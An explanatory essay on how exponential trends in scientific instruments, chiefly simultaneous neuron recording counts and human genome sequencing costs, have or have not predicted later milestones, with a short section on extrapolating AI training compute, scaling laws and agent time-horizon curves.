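# How Well Trends in Scientific Instruments Have Predicted Later Milestones, and What This Implies for AI Scaling Curves

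## What it takes for an instrument trend to predict a milestone

Scientific instruments often improve at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades, and people have used these trends to forecast when an instrument will make something new possible. A typical case is neuroscientists' use of electrodes in living tissue to record the electrical pulses of single neurons. The number of neurons they can record at once has grown since the 1950s. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) recounts how Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording plotted the counts from 56 studies in 2011 and found that they doubled about every 7.4 years. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) extrapolates this growth and estimates that recording every neuron in a mouse brain at once will be possible "between two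 decades and a century from now".

Forecasts about genomes, telescopes and AI systems have the same parts as this one. An instrument metric is a number that measures what an instrument can do or what its use costs, such as neurons recorded at once, dollars per genome, or the diameter of a telescope's mirror. A trend line is a curve fitted to past values of a metric. It is usually an exponential, which looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Extrapolation means extending the line beyond the data. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) review such methods in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*. They also describe fitting a curve and then extending it, and note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

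A milestone is a stated capability or discovery, such as a genome for $1,000 or the first detection of gravitational waves. Recording a whole mouse brain is a milestone, while recording 70 million neurons at once, roughly the number in a mouse's brain, is a value of the metric.

For the mouse forecast to come true, the trend has to continue, reaching the forecast number of neurons has to mean recording the whole mouse brain, and this has to happen by the predicted date. Stevenson and Kording also forecast that physiologists would record about 1,000 neurons at once within some 15 years, and Musacchio judges that this largely held. That milestone was itself a value on the trend line, so reaching the value was enough. Researchers have recorded whole nervous systems in animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the larval zebrafish, but Urai and colleagues point out that these animals are small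 and transparent. A mouse brain is neither. Counts from optical imaging have grown faster than counts from electrodes, but with some loss of speed, signal quality or depth. The trend might therefore one day reach 70 million neurons because a microscope recorded that many near the surface of some larger brain, while the deep parts of a mouse brain still could not be recorded.

### From a line to a date

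An exponential trend line has the formula

N(t) = N0 · 2^((t − t0)/T)

where N0 is the value of the metric at a starting date t0 and T is the doubling time, the time the metric takes to double. (For a cost that falls, T is a halving time and the exponent is negative.) Intuition copes badly with this kind of growth. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, in *Doubling Time*, imagines algae that double every day and cover half a lake after a month. They need one more day to cover the rest.

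To find when the metric reaches a target value N*, solve for the date:

t* = t0 + T · log2(N*/N0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, and it multiplies any error in the doubling time, T. Suppose an instrument follows 1,000 cells in 2020 and a milestone needs 65,536,000, which is 16 doublings away. The predicted date is 2084 if the count doubles every four years and 2100 if it doubles every five. With only three doublings to go, the same one-year error in T would move the date by three years instead of 16.

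Mistakes about the target matter less. A milestone that needs twice as many cells as expected takes one more doubling, or four years, and one that needs ten times as many takes 3.3 more doublings, or about 13 years.

Errors of a year or more in the doubling time T are common. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a neuroscience blog post, lists several estimates of T for the number of neurons recorded with electrodes. Stevenson and Kording estimated 7.4 years, and Stevenson's later update gave 6. The blogger's refit, which weighted the large recent counts more heavily, gave 4.5 years, and a model in which the doubling time itself shrinks gave a current value of 3.6. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got between 4.5 and 5.6, depending on the assumptions. Sixteen doublings would take 118 years at 7.4 years each, but 72 years at 4.5. Stevenson and Kording's uncertainty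 of ±0.4 years would move the date by only about six years. The choice of curve and data moves it by decades, and an error bar around a single fit doesn't include that variation.

### Why exponentials appear

A single technology rarely improves exponentially for long. It follows an S-shaped curve, which *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li et al., 2016) divides into a development phase with slow gains, an expansion phase with fast gains, and a maturity phase in which gains slow again as the technology nears its limits. A decades-long exponential is often several S-curves added together, each from a new technology that takes over as the last one flattens. The paper gives the example of hard drives, whose storage density doubled almost every year for two and a half decades through five different storage technologies.

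The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and τ is the date when the metric reaches half the ceiling. Long before τ, the formula is almost exactly exponential, so the early data follow a straight line on the logarithmic plot. Someone with only those data can learn almost nothing about where the ceiling is.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found successive S-curves in the trend behind Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. They took the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013 and fitted both plain exponentials and sums of logistic curves. A sum of six logistic curves, or waves, fitted best. In a typical wave, density rose about tenfold in some six years and then hardly grew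 for at least three. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so a forecaster who estimated T from only the steep six years would get a doubling time of about 1.8 years. The waves lasted nine years on average, including the flat stretches, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 33 months. Burg and Ausubel got the same figure when they fitted one exponential to the data after 1973. Over 16 doublings, a forecast based on the steep stretch would be about 14 years too early.

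Particle accelerators show why one technology levels off and how another replaces it. A cyclotron, the circular machine that Ernest Lawrence and Stanley Livingston ran in 1931, pushes particles with an electric field that alternates at a constant frequency. Close to the speed of light, a particle gains energy but hardly any speed, so it falls out of step with the field. The synchrocyclotron of the 1940s solved this by varying the frequency, and other designs followed. According to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, Livingston noticed that new kinds of machine raised the energy record tenfold every six years. *Big and Small*, by the astronomer Ron Ekers (2009), similarly describes how each type of accelerator reaches a ceiling while the highest energy across all types grows exponentially, by a factor of 10^10 in 60 years.

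Ekers found successive technologies in radio telescopes too, and his figures show how unreliable a stated doubling time can be. He writes that the telescopes' sensitivity had risen by a factor of 10^5 since 1940, doubling every three years. But a factor of 10^5 is 16.6 doublings, which would take only 50 years at that rate. Over the 69 years from 1940 to his talk, that factor works out to one doubling about every four years.

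People disagree about how far one can rely on the next S-curve. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a study of patents, cites consistent evidence that whole technologies improve exponentially over the long term, each at its own rate, as long as one plots the record performance across the field rather than that of a single firm or component. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil goes further. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique, he accepts that each technology levels off but holds that technology as a whole climbs "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before, without end.

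Adding S-curves together doesn't guarantee that another one will start, though. Ekers takes from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price three things that can happen when exponential growth reaches a ceiling: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a change of technology or organisation starts a new period of growth. Ekers then draws what he calls a rather simplified conclusion, that the fields active today are all still growing exponentially because the others have died. Even if that is too simple, the well-known trend lines are mostly the ones that lasted. A forecaster who wants a base rate therefore needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one, that includes the trends that stopped.

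### What ends a trend line

Physical limits are the obvious reason for an instrument trend to end, as with the cyclotron. A trend can also end for lack of money. Ekers describes how astronomy moved from instruments that one researcher could afford to those funded by institutes, then nations, then groups of nations. Each move raised the limit on resources, but there is no larger funder after groups of nations. A trend can also end because demand falls, even though the machine still works. Hospitals once treated cancer with betatrons, a type of electron accelerator, but Symmetry reports that demand began to fall in the 1970s because of the machines' cost and size.

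A switch to another method can also make progress faster than the trend predicted. Muir and colleagues put the cost of a personal genome at $340,000 in 2008 and $4,200 in 2015, which is 6.3 halvings. In the decade before 2008, the cost had fallen at roughly the pace of Moore's law. At one halving every two years, a forecaster starting from the 2008 price would have expected $4,200 around 2021. New sequencing machines brought it about six years sooner. Scientists often hope a forecast will fail this way. Kording told Caltech that "everyone in neuroscience wants to see Stevenson's law die", because at the rate he and Stevenson had measured, recording from the whole brain is so far off. A jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate is a discontinuity.

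### Three AI curves

People now extend three different curves to forecast AI, and only two of them have time on the horizontal axis.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Of the three curves, this one is the most like a trend in telescope diameter, because it measures the size of what people build. The spending behind it is also visible, with the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year.

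A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its training compute, its size and the amount of data. In its simplest form it is

E(C) = E_min + a · C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E_min is an error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. There is no date in it. Suppose, to make up a case, that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the error above the floor. At five times a year a tenfold increase takes 17 months, so the error would fall by that fifth every 17 months. If developers slowed down and only doubled compute each year, the same step would take 40 months. The scaling law would be exactly as accurate as before, and every date that someone had derived from it would be wrong. A forecaster who uses a scaling law therefore needs a trend line for compute as well, and also some reason to think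 that a given error brings a given ability.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon to measure an AI agent's ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and reads off the length where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them.

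METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series and every 130.8 days from 2023 on. Sixteen doublings would take 8.6 years at the first rate and 5.7 years at the second. METR has declined to fit an S-curve, arguing that growth has not slowed and that small differences in early data would produce wildly different ceilings. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a bend in the trend beyond that point could come from the test rather than the systems.

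### Evidence and scoring

Five kinds of evidence bear on how often instrument trends have predicted milestones. The first is long measured series, such as those for neurons, genomes, telescopes and accelerators, which show whether trends continue. The second is dated forecasts, which name a milestone and a year and so test all three conditions together. The third is forecasts whose target came from physical theory. For example, physicists could calculate how sensitive a detector had to be to register gravitational waves, so they knew N* before the instrument existed. The fourth is statistical back-tests of many technologies at once, which make forecasts using only the data available at some past date and compare them with what followed. The fifth is the record of AI extrapolations, which is the most directly relevant to AI but also the shortest.

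Each case gets two marks, one for the trend line and one for the milestone. The line held if later values of the metric stayed near it, and otherwise it broke, towards faster or slower progress. The milestone came early, on time or late, or has not been reached. What counts as on time depends on how far ahead the forecaster was looking, since a two-year slip matters more in a five-year forecast than in a thirty-year one. Where the forecaster gave a range, any date inside it counts as on time, although this is easy to achieve with a range as wide as the one for the mouse brain. A forecast whose date is still in the future gets a mark only for its line.

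## Counts of neurons recorded at once, 1950s to 2026

Ian Stevenson still updates the neuron counts that he and Konrad Kording plotted in 2011. His web page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, starts the series around 1950, when neuroscientists began using several electrodes at once. One review traces the earliest simultaneous recording to a frog's leg nerve in 1929. Readers email Stevenson the studies he has missed, and people notice large recordings more, so the series probably follows the best recordings of each period rather than what an ordinary laboratory could do.

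### What counts as one neuron

A neuron signals by firing spikes, which are voltage changes that last about two milliseconds. An electrode in the nearby tissue picks up a faint copy of each spike, and the copy weakens with distance. An electrode usually picks up several cells, and the same cell usually reaches several electrodes, so neuroscientists use spike-sorting software to tell the cells apart. The software groups spikes by their shape and by their strength on neighbouring electrodes, and each group is counted as one neuron. The groups can be partly checked because a neuron can't fire again for a short time after a spike, so a group with two spikes closer together than that must contain more than one cell. Urai and colleagues note that laboratories don't agree on how to sort spikes and still correct much of the output by hand. Sorting is also biased toward cells with large or frequent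 spikes, so a quiet neuron right beside the electrode may never be counted.

The Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon needle released in 2017, has 960 recording sites. Chen and Pesaran (2021), in *Improving scalability in systems neuroscience*, point out that it can read only 384 of them at a time, each through its own channel. A single neuron often shows up on more than a dozen sites, according to *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes*, so the number of channels is not the number of neurons recorded. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, recorded from mice with two new probes of 1,536 channels each. From the 3,072 channels they got an average of 1,139 well-separated neurons per session, about one for every 2.7 channels.

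The trend a forecaster sees can depend entirely on the metric. *Neuropixels 2.0* (Steinmetz, Aydin and Lebedeva, 2021) presented a probe with more than 5,000 sites but still only 384 channels. The monkey version, in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, had 4,416 sites and also 384 channels. Between 2017 and 2021, sites per probe rose fivefold while channels per probe did not change.

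Counts also depend on how strict the spike sorting is. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports 621,733 neurons from 699 insertions of Neuropixels probes, or about 890 per insertion. At Chang and colleagues' yield, a probe's 384 channels would give about 140. Most of that gap probably comes from different rules for accepting a group of spikes as a neuron.

Calcium imaging films neurons through a microscope instead of using electrodes. Researchers alter an animal's neurons to make a fluorescent protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. *Multiregion neuronal activity* (Machado, Kauvar and Deisseroth, 2022) compares the two methods. With imaging, researchers can choose which types of cell to watch and find the same cells again days later, both of which are hard with electrodes. Electrodes register spikes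 directly, with timing finer than a millisecond, whereas the glow rises and fades too slowly to show single spikes in many neurons. Imaging can also make neurons hard to count. Software that analysed films of the whole upper surface of a mouse's brain picked out thousands of light sources, but a comparison with a sharper microscope suggested that each source came from between one and 15 neurons.

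### The forecast of 1,000 neurons

Stevenson and Kording forecast that 1,000 neurons would be recorded at once in fifteen years. Fifteen years is about two doublings at 7.4 years each, so their forecast must have started from about 250 neurons. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) gives the same figure for electrode arrays at the time.

Yongjia, a circuit designer blogging at Delft University of Technology, also extrapolated this trend and put a recording of all 100 billion neurons in a human brain 220 years away. That is about 30 doublings, which implies a start of about 100 neurons. The starting points probably differ because 250 was close to the record and 100 was close to the fitted line, which runs below the best recordings. Starting from 100 instead of 250 makes every date about ten years later.

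Electrodes reached 1,000 neurons in about 2019, seven years before the forecast's deadline. By then researchers had inserted eight Neuropixels probes at once into awake mice, and *Power Laws in Empirical Eigenvalue Spectra* uses those recordings. Eight of the original probes have 3,072 channels in total, as many as the two newer probes Chang and colleagues used. Calcium imaging reached 1,000 neurons sooner. Marblestone and colleagues describe microscopes that could follow hundreds to thousands of neurons in behaving mice by 2013. Stevenson and Kording had cited both wire arrays and calcium imaging as reasons to think 1,000 was feasible, so either method satisfies the forecast.

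The milestone counts as on time, because "within 15 years" covers any date up to 2026. The record grew faster than the old line predicted, doubling every four years from 250 neurons in 2011 to 1,000 in 2019. But the line was about right for a typical session with new equipment. Chang and colleagues reported an average of 1,139 neurons per session in July 2026, 15 years after the forecast, which is almost exactly what the line predicted.

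### How the fit changes the date

Researchers usually fit such a trend by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the counts, which gives a 1960s study of two neurons the same weight as a recent study of 2,000. Patrick Mineault, who writes the xcorr blog, gave the recent, larger counts more weight by using Poisson regression, which assumes that a count's variance equals its mean, so larger counts are proportionally more precise. If growth has been speeding up, this method gives a shorter doubling time than the straight-line fit.

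His other model, which produced the 3.6-year estimate, is a double exponential, so it curves upwards even on a logarithmic plot. The estimate's 95% interval is only 3.5 to 3.7 years, and every other published estimate falls outside it.

The table assumes each doubling time stays constant. One column projects the count from 250 neurons in 2011 to 2026. The other covers growth from 1,000 neurons to the roughly 70 million in a mouse brain, which takes 16.1 doublings.

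| Estimate | Doubling time (years) | Neurons expected in 2026 | Years from 1,000 neurons to a mouse brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 | 1,000 | 119 |
| Stevenson's later update | 6 | 1,400 | 97 |
| Stevenson's 2021 reply, slow end | 5.6 | 1,600 | 90 |
| xcorr, Poisson fit, and the fast end of Stevenson's reply | 4.5 | 2,500 | 72 |
| xcorr, double exponential | 3.6 | 4,500 | 58 |

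*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts electrode recordings with high-density probes at several thousand neurons. The record count has therefore stayed closer to the two fastest estimates than to the older ones.

Urai and colleagues gave a range of two decades to a century for recording a whole mouse brain. The six-year doubling time gives a result close to the upper end. The lower end would need a doubling every 15 months, which is far faster than any electrode fit and makes sense only if imaging is included. Microscopes could film a million neurons in 2021, and a mouse brain is only 6.1 doublings beyond that. Mineault estimated that imaging counts doubled in a little under two years, a pace that would reach a whole mouse brain in about 12 years. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026) gives a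 doubling time of 1.5 years, which would shorten that to nine. Mineault trusted his imaging estimate less than the others because the counts were so scattered that he had to change the model and fix one of its parameters by hand. He warned that new data could change the result a great deal.

Mineault also projected that electrodes would record a million neurons at once by 2045. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 years, the count would grow from 1,000 neurons in 2021 to only about 100,000 by then. Reaching a million requires the doubling time to keep shrinking and to average about 2.4 years over the period. The projection therefore depends mostly on the assumption that growth will keep accelerating, and he noted that he had not included an upper limit.

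### The Brain Activity Map and light beads microscopy

In March 2013, eleven scientists sought funding for the Brain Activity Map, a large public programme to build tools for recording and controlling whole circuits of neurons. With that funding, they expected researchers to be able to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years and at least ten times as many by year ten. By year 15, they thought, researchers should be able to observe a million neurons with much less invasive methods. A tenfold rise in five years is a doubling every 18 months, about five times as fast as the trend that Stevenson and Kording had measured.

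Researchers met the five-year target almost immediately if recordings from any animal at any speed count. Marblestone and colleagues (2013) cite a microscope that scanned about 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish every 1.25 seconds. Recording from mice was harder, and before 2021 microscopes that split a laser beam into several delayed copies had recorded only 12,000 neurons at once, according to The Transmitter's *'Light beads' method images activity across the mouse brain*.

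Then Demas, Manley and colleagues (2021), in *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*, filmed about a million neurons in a mouse. Their technique, light beads microscopy, builds on the two-photon microscope, which scans a focused laser through the tissue and collects the glow from one point at a time. After each pulse the microscope has to wait about seven nanoseconds for the glow to fade. An ordinary laser of this kind either fires too fast to fit in more points or leaves most of the gap between pulses unused. Demas and colleagues send each pulse into a ring of mirrors, and a little light escapes on every lap. This produces 30 pulses, each 6.7 nanoseconds behind the last and focused about 16 micrometres higher in the brain. All 30 fit into the 200 nanoseconds before the next laser pulse, so the microscope covers half a millimetre of depth in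 the time it would otherwise need for a single layer. It reads 141 million points a second.

That rate is fixed, so a larger volume can be recorded fewer times per second. Demas and colleagues recorded more than 200,000 neurons about five times a second in a block of 3 by 5 by 0.5 millimetres. To record a million neurons, they enlarged the block to 5.4 by 6 by 0.5 millimetres, a bit over twice the volume, and the rate fell to about two a second. They also sampled points five micrometres apart, because wider spacing made the software miss or confuse cells. A depth of half a millimetre covers only the upper layers of the cortex, and the larger block is about 4% of the mouse brain by volume.

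Light beads microscopy takes two frames a second, about 500 times too slow to catch the fastest trains of spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues adjust for speed by multiplying the number of neurons by the sampling rate, which they cap at 200 a second. Light beads microscopy recorded nearly 900 times as many neurons as Chang and colleagues did with electrodes, but it scores only about nine times as high on this measure. The same measure has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

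The accuracy of the Brain Activity Map forecast thus depends on the speed of the recording. Slow imaging reached a million neurons seven years early, although it still requires an opening in the skull and a mouse whose head can't move, and the proposers had in mind a much less invasive method. But they wanted to map activity with millisecond resolution, and recordings at that speed missed even the five-year target of tens of thousands of neurons. Electrodes still haven't reached it. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond to a neuron's voltage instead of its calcium, has recently come close in larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

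The count from imaging has also stopped growing. Zanichelli and colleagues still put the figure for mice at about a million in 2025, whereas a trend line that doubled every two years from the 2021 record would have reached four million. Light beads microscopy brought an 83-fold jump over earlier split-beam microscopes, equal to nearly 13 years of progress at that rate, and the count then stayed flat.

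### What larger counts brought

Stevenson and Kording also measured what extra neurons are worth. They tried to predict when a given neuron would spike. A model that relies only on what the animal sees or how it moves treats each neuron separately, so recording more neurons doesn't improve it. A model that also takes in the activity of the other neurons does improve. In data from both motor and visual cortex, its accuracy A rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons N:

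A(N) ≈ a + b · log2(N)

Each doubling of N, the number of neurons recorded at once, raises prediction accuracy by the same amount, b. If N doubles every seven years, accuracy rises by b every seven years, so exponential growth in N brings only linear growth in accuracy. The recordings contained a tiny share of the cells that influence any one neuron, and Musacchio reports Stevenson and Kording's caveat that accuracy should level off once a recording includes most of them.

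Chang and colleagues found a similar gain in 2026 when they decoded a mouse's tongue and jaw movements from its neural activity. Decoding was more accurate in recordings with more neurons, though the gain was smaller for movements that were already hard to decode. Larger recordings help most with questions about connections, because the number of pairs among N neurons is N(N − 1)/2. Going from 285 neurons, the yield they simulated for standard probes, to 1,139 raises the number of pairs from about 40,000 to about 648,000. They found more statistical links between neurons in one recording with all eight prongs of the two new probes than in four simulated successive recordings with the same total number of channels.

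Urai and colleagues write that neuroscientists had correctly expected larger recordings to speed up experiments and strengthen their statistics, but had not expected what the recordings showed. Signals about a task were sparse and scattered across the brain, and signals about the animal's movements, including idle fidgets, often obscured them. Some computations were visible only in the joint activity of many cells. That joint activity was often simple. In one study of monkeys, researchers could read the animal's choice from a single combined signal almost as well as from the full dataset. Networks with little built-in structure could also produce orderly sequences of firing.

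It isn't clear how much of this depended on the number of neurons recorded at once. Urai and colleagues concede that researchers could have made some of the observations by recording many neurons one after another. Twelve laboratories built the brain-wide map in a similar way, pooling recordings from 139 mice to cover 279 brain areas and more than 600,000 neurons without any unusually large single recording.

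The milestone people most often associate with the trend is a recording of a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues define this strictly, as recording more than 90% of the neurons at once with single spikes visible, and find no such recording in any organism. The closest recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*, both with calcium imaging that is too slow to show single spikes. Neuroscientists long ago recorded more than 302 neurons at once in other animals, and have since reached a million in a mouse, but they have not recorded all 302 neurons in the worm.

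### Physical limits

Marblestone and colleagues calculated the data rate needed to record every neuron in a mouse brain, which has about 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres. A device has to check each neuron 1,000 times a second to catch the fastest spikes. At one bit per check, that makes 75 billion bits a second, which they round up to 100 billion.

Heat limits how a device inside the brain could handle all this data. Brain tissue tolerates about two degrees of warming for some hours, and blood carries the heat away. The power P that the brain can absorb at a steady temperature is approximately

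P = ρ · C · f · m · ΔT

where ρ is the density of blood, C its heat capacity, f the blood flow per gram of tissue, m the mass of the brain and ΔT the warming. With their figures, blood removes about 0.038 watts per gram for each degree, so a half-gram brain can take about 40 milliwatts. The brain itself runs on about 15. Dividing 40 milliwatts by 100 billion bits leaves 0.4 picojoules to detect, process and send each bit.

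These constraints can be relaxed somewhat. A neuron that fires five times a second produces only about 45 bits of information a second, so a device could compress its data about 20-fold before sending it. The brain also takes two or three minutes to warm up fully, so short experiments could use more power. Marblestone and colleagues call their estimates first approximations, but still conclude that every existing method needs to improve by orders of magnitude.

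For imaging, the obstacle is that brain tissue scatters light. Demas and colleagues use a scattering length of about 200 micrometres, so the laser power needed for an equally clear signal grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, with every 200 micrometres of depth. The power needed is 12 times that at the surface at a depth of half a millimetre, about 150 times at one millimetre, and roughly 500 million times at four millimetres, around the middle of a mouse's brain. Extending the imaging trend to 70 million neurons by the early 2030s assumes that the remaining neurons are as easy to film as those near the surface, and they aren't. Marblestone and colleagues suggest putting light detectors inside the brain, within a few scattering lengths of the neurons.

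Electrodes can go deep, but each one displaces tissue and needs wiring. Even so, David Kleinfeld and colleagues argued in 2019 that rigid electrodes could in principle record from nearly every neuron in the cortex. They based this on the strength of materials, the noise in the signals and the heat of the electronics. Urai and colleagues also consider it possible in principle. But the cortex is only part of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording from whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They think mapping the wiring of dead brains will advance further because it doesn't require keeping an animal alive.

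### Human implants

Counts are much lower in people than in mice, and surgeons have stricter limits on what they can insert. Researchers have used Neuropixels probes in human patients, but Zanichelli and colleagues say human recordings are confined to clinical settings and tiny volumes of brain. Companies are building implants that stay in place for years. Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, and some of the threads pulled out of the brain in the following weeks.

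An implant that lets a paralysed patient move a cursor or produce speech, and keeps working, may need to record only a few hundred neurons, so its makers have less reason than mouse researchers to pursue record counts. Going from 1,000 neurons to all 80 billion or so in a human brain would take about 26 doublings, or about 95 years at the fastest doubling time in the table and 194 at the slowest.

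## The cost of sequencing a human genome, 2001 to 2026

The cost of reading one person's DNA has fallen much faster than neuron counts have grown, and much less evenly. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), tracked this cost at the sequencing centres it funded. The cost per genome fell from $95,263,072 in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022, when the series ends. In November 2026, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023), which charts the same data, still stopped at 2022. None of these figures are adjusted for inflation.

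### What the institute counted

A human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Sequencing machines can't read them in one pass, so laboratories break the DNA into fragments, read those, and use software to put them in order. Each base has to appear in several fragments to catch errors and close gaps, and the average number of times is called the coverage. NHGRI calculated the cost of a genome as

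cost per genome = c · 3,000 · k

where c is the average cost of reading a million bases during the quarter and k is the coverage. It set k at 6 for the machines in use until 2007, at 10 for a single quarter, and at 30 from April 2008, because the newer machines read much shorter fragments. In October 2005, c was $767, so a genome cost 767 × 3,000 × 6, or $13.8 million.

For most of the period, the centres were not sequencing the genome that this formula describes. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the centres spent years on chimpanzees, honeybees, sea urchins and other species, and that human DNA became most of their output only in 2009. The dog genome, published in 2005, is about the size of the human genome. The whole project cost about $30 million, more than twice the figure the formula gives for October of that year.

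NHGRI counted labour, chemicals, utilities, overheads, initial data processing and the price of the machines spread over three years. It left out quality control, the development of new methods, computers, and all later analysis, such as assembling the fragments, finding where a person's DNA differs from the standard human sequence, and working out what the differences mean. These omissions hardly mattered when a genome cost millions of dollars, but at $525 the excluded work can easily cost more than the sequencing.

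### From $95 million to $525

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, print the full series. It falls into these phases:

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | halved every 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | halved every 5 months |
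| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | halved in 4 years |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 | $1,363 | fell threefold in one quarter |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 | $525 | halved every 5 years |

The cost halved every 14 months on average over the whole series, but in each phase it fell either much faster or more slowly than that.

Until October 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, named after the biochemist Frederick Sanger. An enzyme copies a DNA fragment many times. A few of the bases supplied to it carry a dye and stop the copying where they attach, which produces copies of every possible length. The machine pulls the copies through a thin tube that sorts them by length, and reading the dyes at their ends in order gives the sequence. The centres made the method cheaper by automating it and running it on a huge scale.

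The machines that replaced Sanger sequencing fix millions of DNA fragments to a surface and read them all at once, mostly by adding dyed bases step by step and photographing the result. According to NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010), around 2004, 100 Sanger machines took three to four months to produce a good draft of a human genome, for about $10 million. By 2010, one new machine did it in about a week for $20,000.

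The cost of reading a million bases fell about 4,600-fold between October 2007 and October 2011. The cost of a genome fell only 923-fold, because the short fragments required five times the coverage. The short fragments also made some research harder. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand point out that by 2004 researchers could detect large rearrangements of DNA with Sanger machines, though at a prohibitive cost, but the cheap machines could not fully detect them.

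The sudden drop in 2015 came with a new Illumina machine, the HiSeq X Ten. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, its chemistry was largely the same as before, and the gain came from running many instruments in parallel.

### Two extrapolations

A forecast made in September 2001 using Moore's law, with the cost halving every two years, would have put the $1,000 genome in late 2034, because going from $95 million to $1,000 takes 16.5 halvings, or 33 years. The series first fell below $1,000 in February 2019, at $989, more than 15 years earlier. NHGRI publishes a Moore's law line next to its data, and by May 2022 that line was at $78,229, about 149 times the measured cost.

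A forecast based on past sequencing costs instead of Moore's law would have been somewhat more accurate. In the six years to October 2007, the cost halved every 1.6 years. Extending that trend would have put the $1,000 genome in 2028, still nine years too late.

Four years later, the same approach gave an error in the other direction. From October 2007 to October 2011 the cost fell by a factor of 5.5 a year. Extending that pace gives a $1,000 genome around the end of 2012, a one-dollar genome in January 2017 and a one-cent genome in 2019. It also gives a cost of about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022, when the measured cost was nearly five million times higher.

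In July 2011 the computational biologist John Quackenbush (2011) extended NHGRI's figures by assuming that the cost would keep falling by a third every quarter. He predicted $1,143 by October 2012 and $94 by April 2014, but the actual figures were $6,618 and $4,920. To be conservative, he had started from NHGRI's estimate of $13,835 when Illumina was already advertising genomes for about $4,000. The starting point mattered much less than the assumed rate of decline. Khan (2011), in *The $50 genome in 2014?*, quotes the anthropologist John Hawks, who expected a genome with four-fold coverage to cost less than $100, and perhaps less than $50, before the end of 2014. By NHGRI's accounting, that much sequence cost about $530 in January 2015.

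Both men wrote during the last year of the collapse in cost, when the recent data looked most impressive. They had measured the switch from one technology to another, which can happen only once for each pair of technologies. Extrapolating from that switch was the same mistake as fitting a line to one steep wave of chip density, and it made Quackenbush's forecast wrong by a factor of 52 in less than three years.

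### A funded target for 2014

Howard Jacob's *The $1,000 Genome Is Here* (2014) dates the idea of a $1,000 genome to an NHGRI retreat in December 2001. In February 2004, NIH invited researchers to apply for grants to reach that price. Sequencing a mammal's genome then cost $10 million to $50 million, and NIH wanted to cut that at least 10,000-fold, an effort "likely to require as much as ten years". Jeffery Schloss, who ran the programme, writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that costs were to fall a hundredfold in five years and another hundredfold in the next five.

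NIH's target of a 10,000-fold cut in ten years required costs to halve every nine months. At the time, they were halving about every 20 months, a rate that would have taken about 24 years to reach $1,000. NIH therefore chose a date earlier than the trend implied, rather than extrapolating from it, and paid people to reach the target faster.

NIH also treated the date as an estimate, and its *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2008), from a later round of the programme, discussed what would follow if the estimate of about 2014 was correct. But a target differs from a forecast because announcing it with money attached changes what people do. Schloss counts 67 lead researchers who received awards between 2004 and 2013, 35 of whom had never had an NIH grant. He writes that the programme helped fund versions of nearly all the new sequencing technologies now on sale. Moore's law has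 a similar history. In *More than Moore's Mores* (2018), the historian Joseph November cites the view that Moore's prediction became self-fulfilling because the semiconductor industry shared a roadmap of what engineers had to achieve and when.

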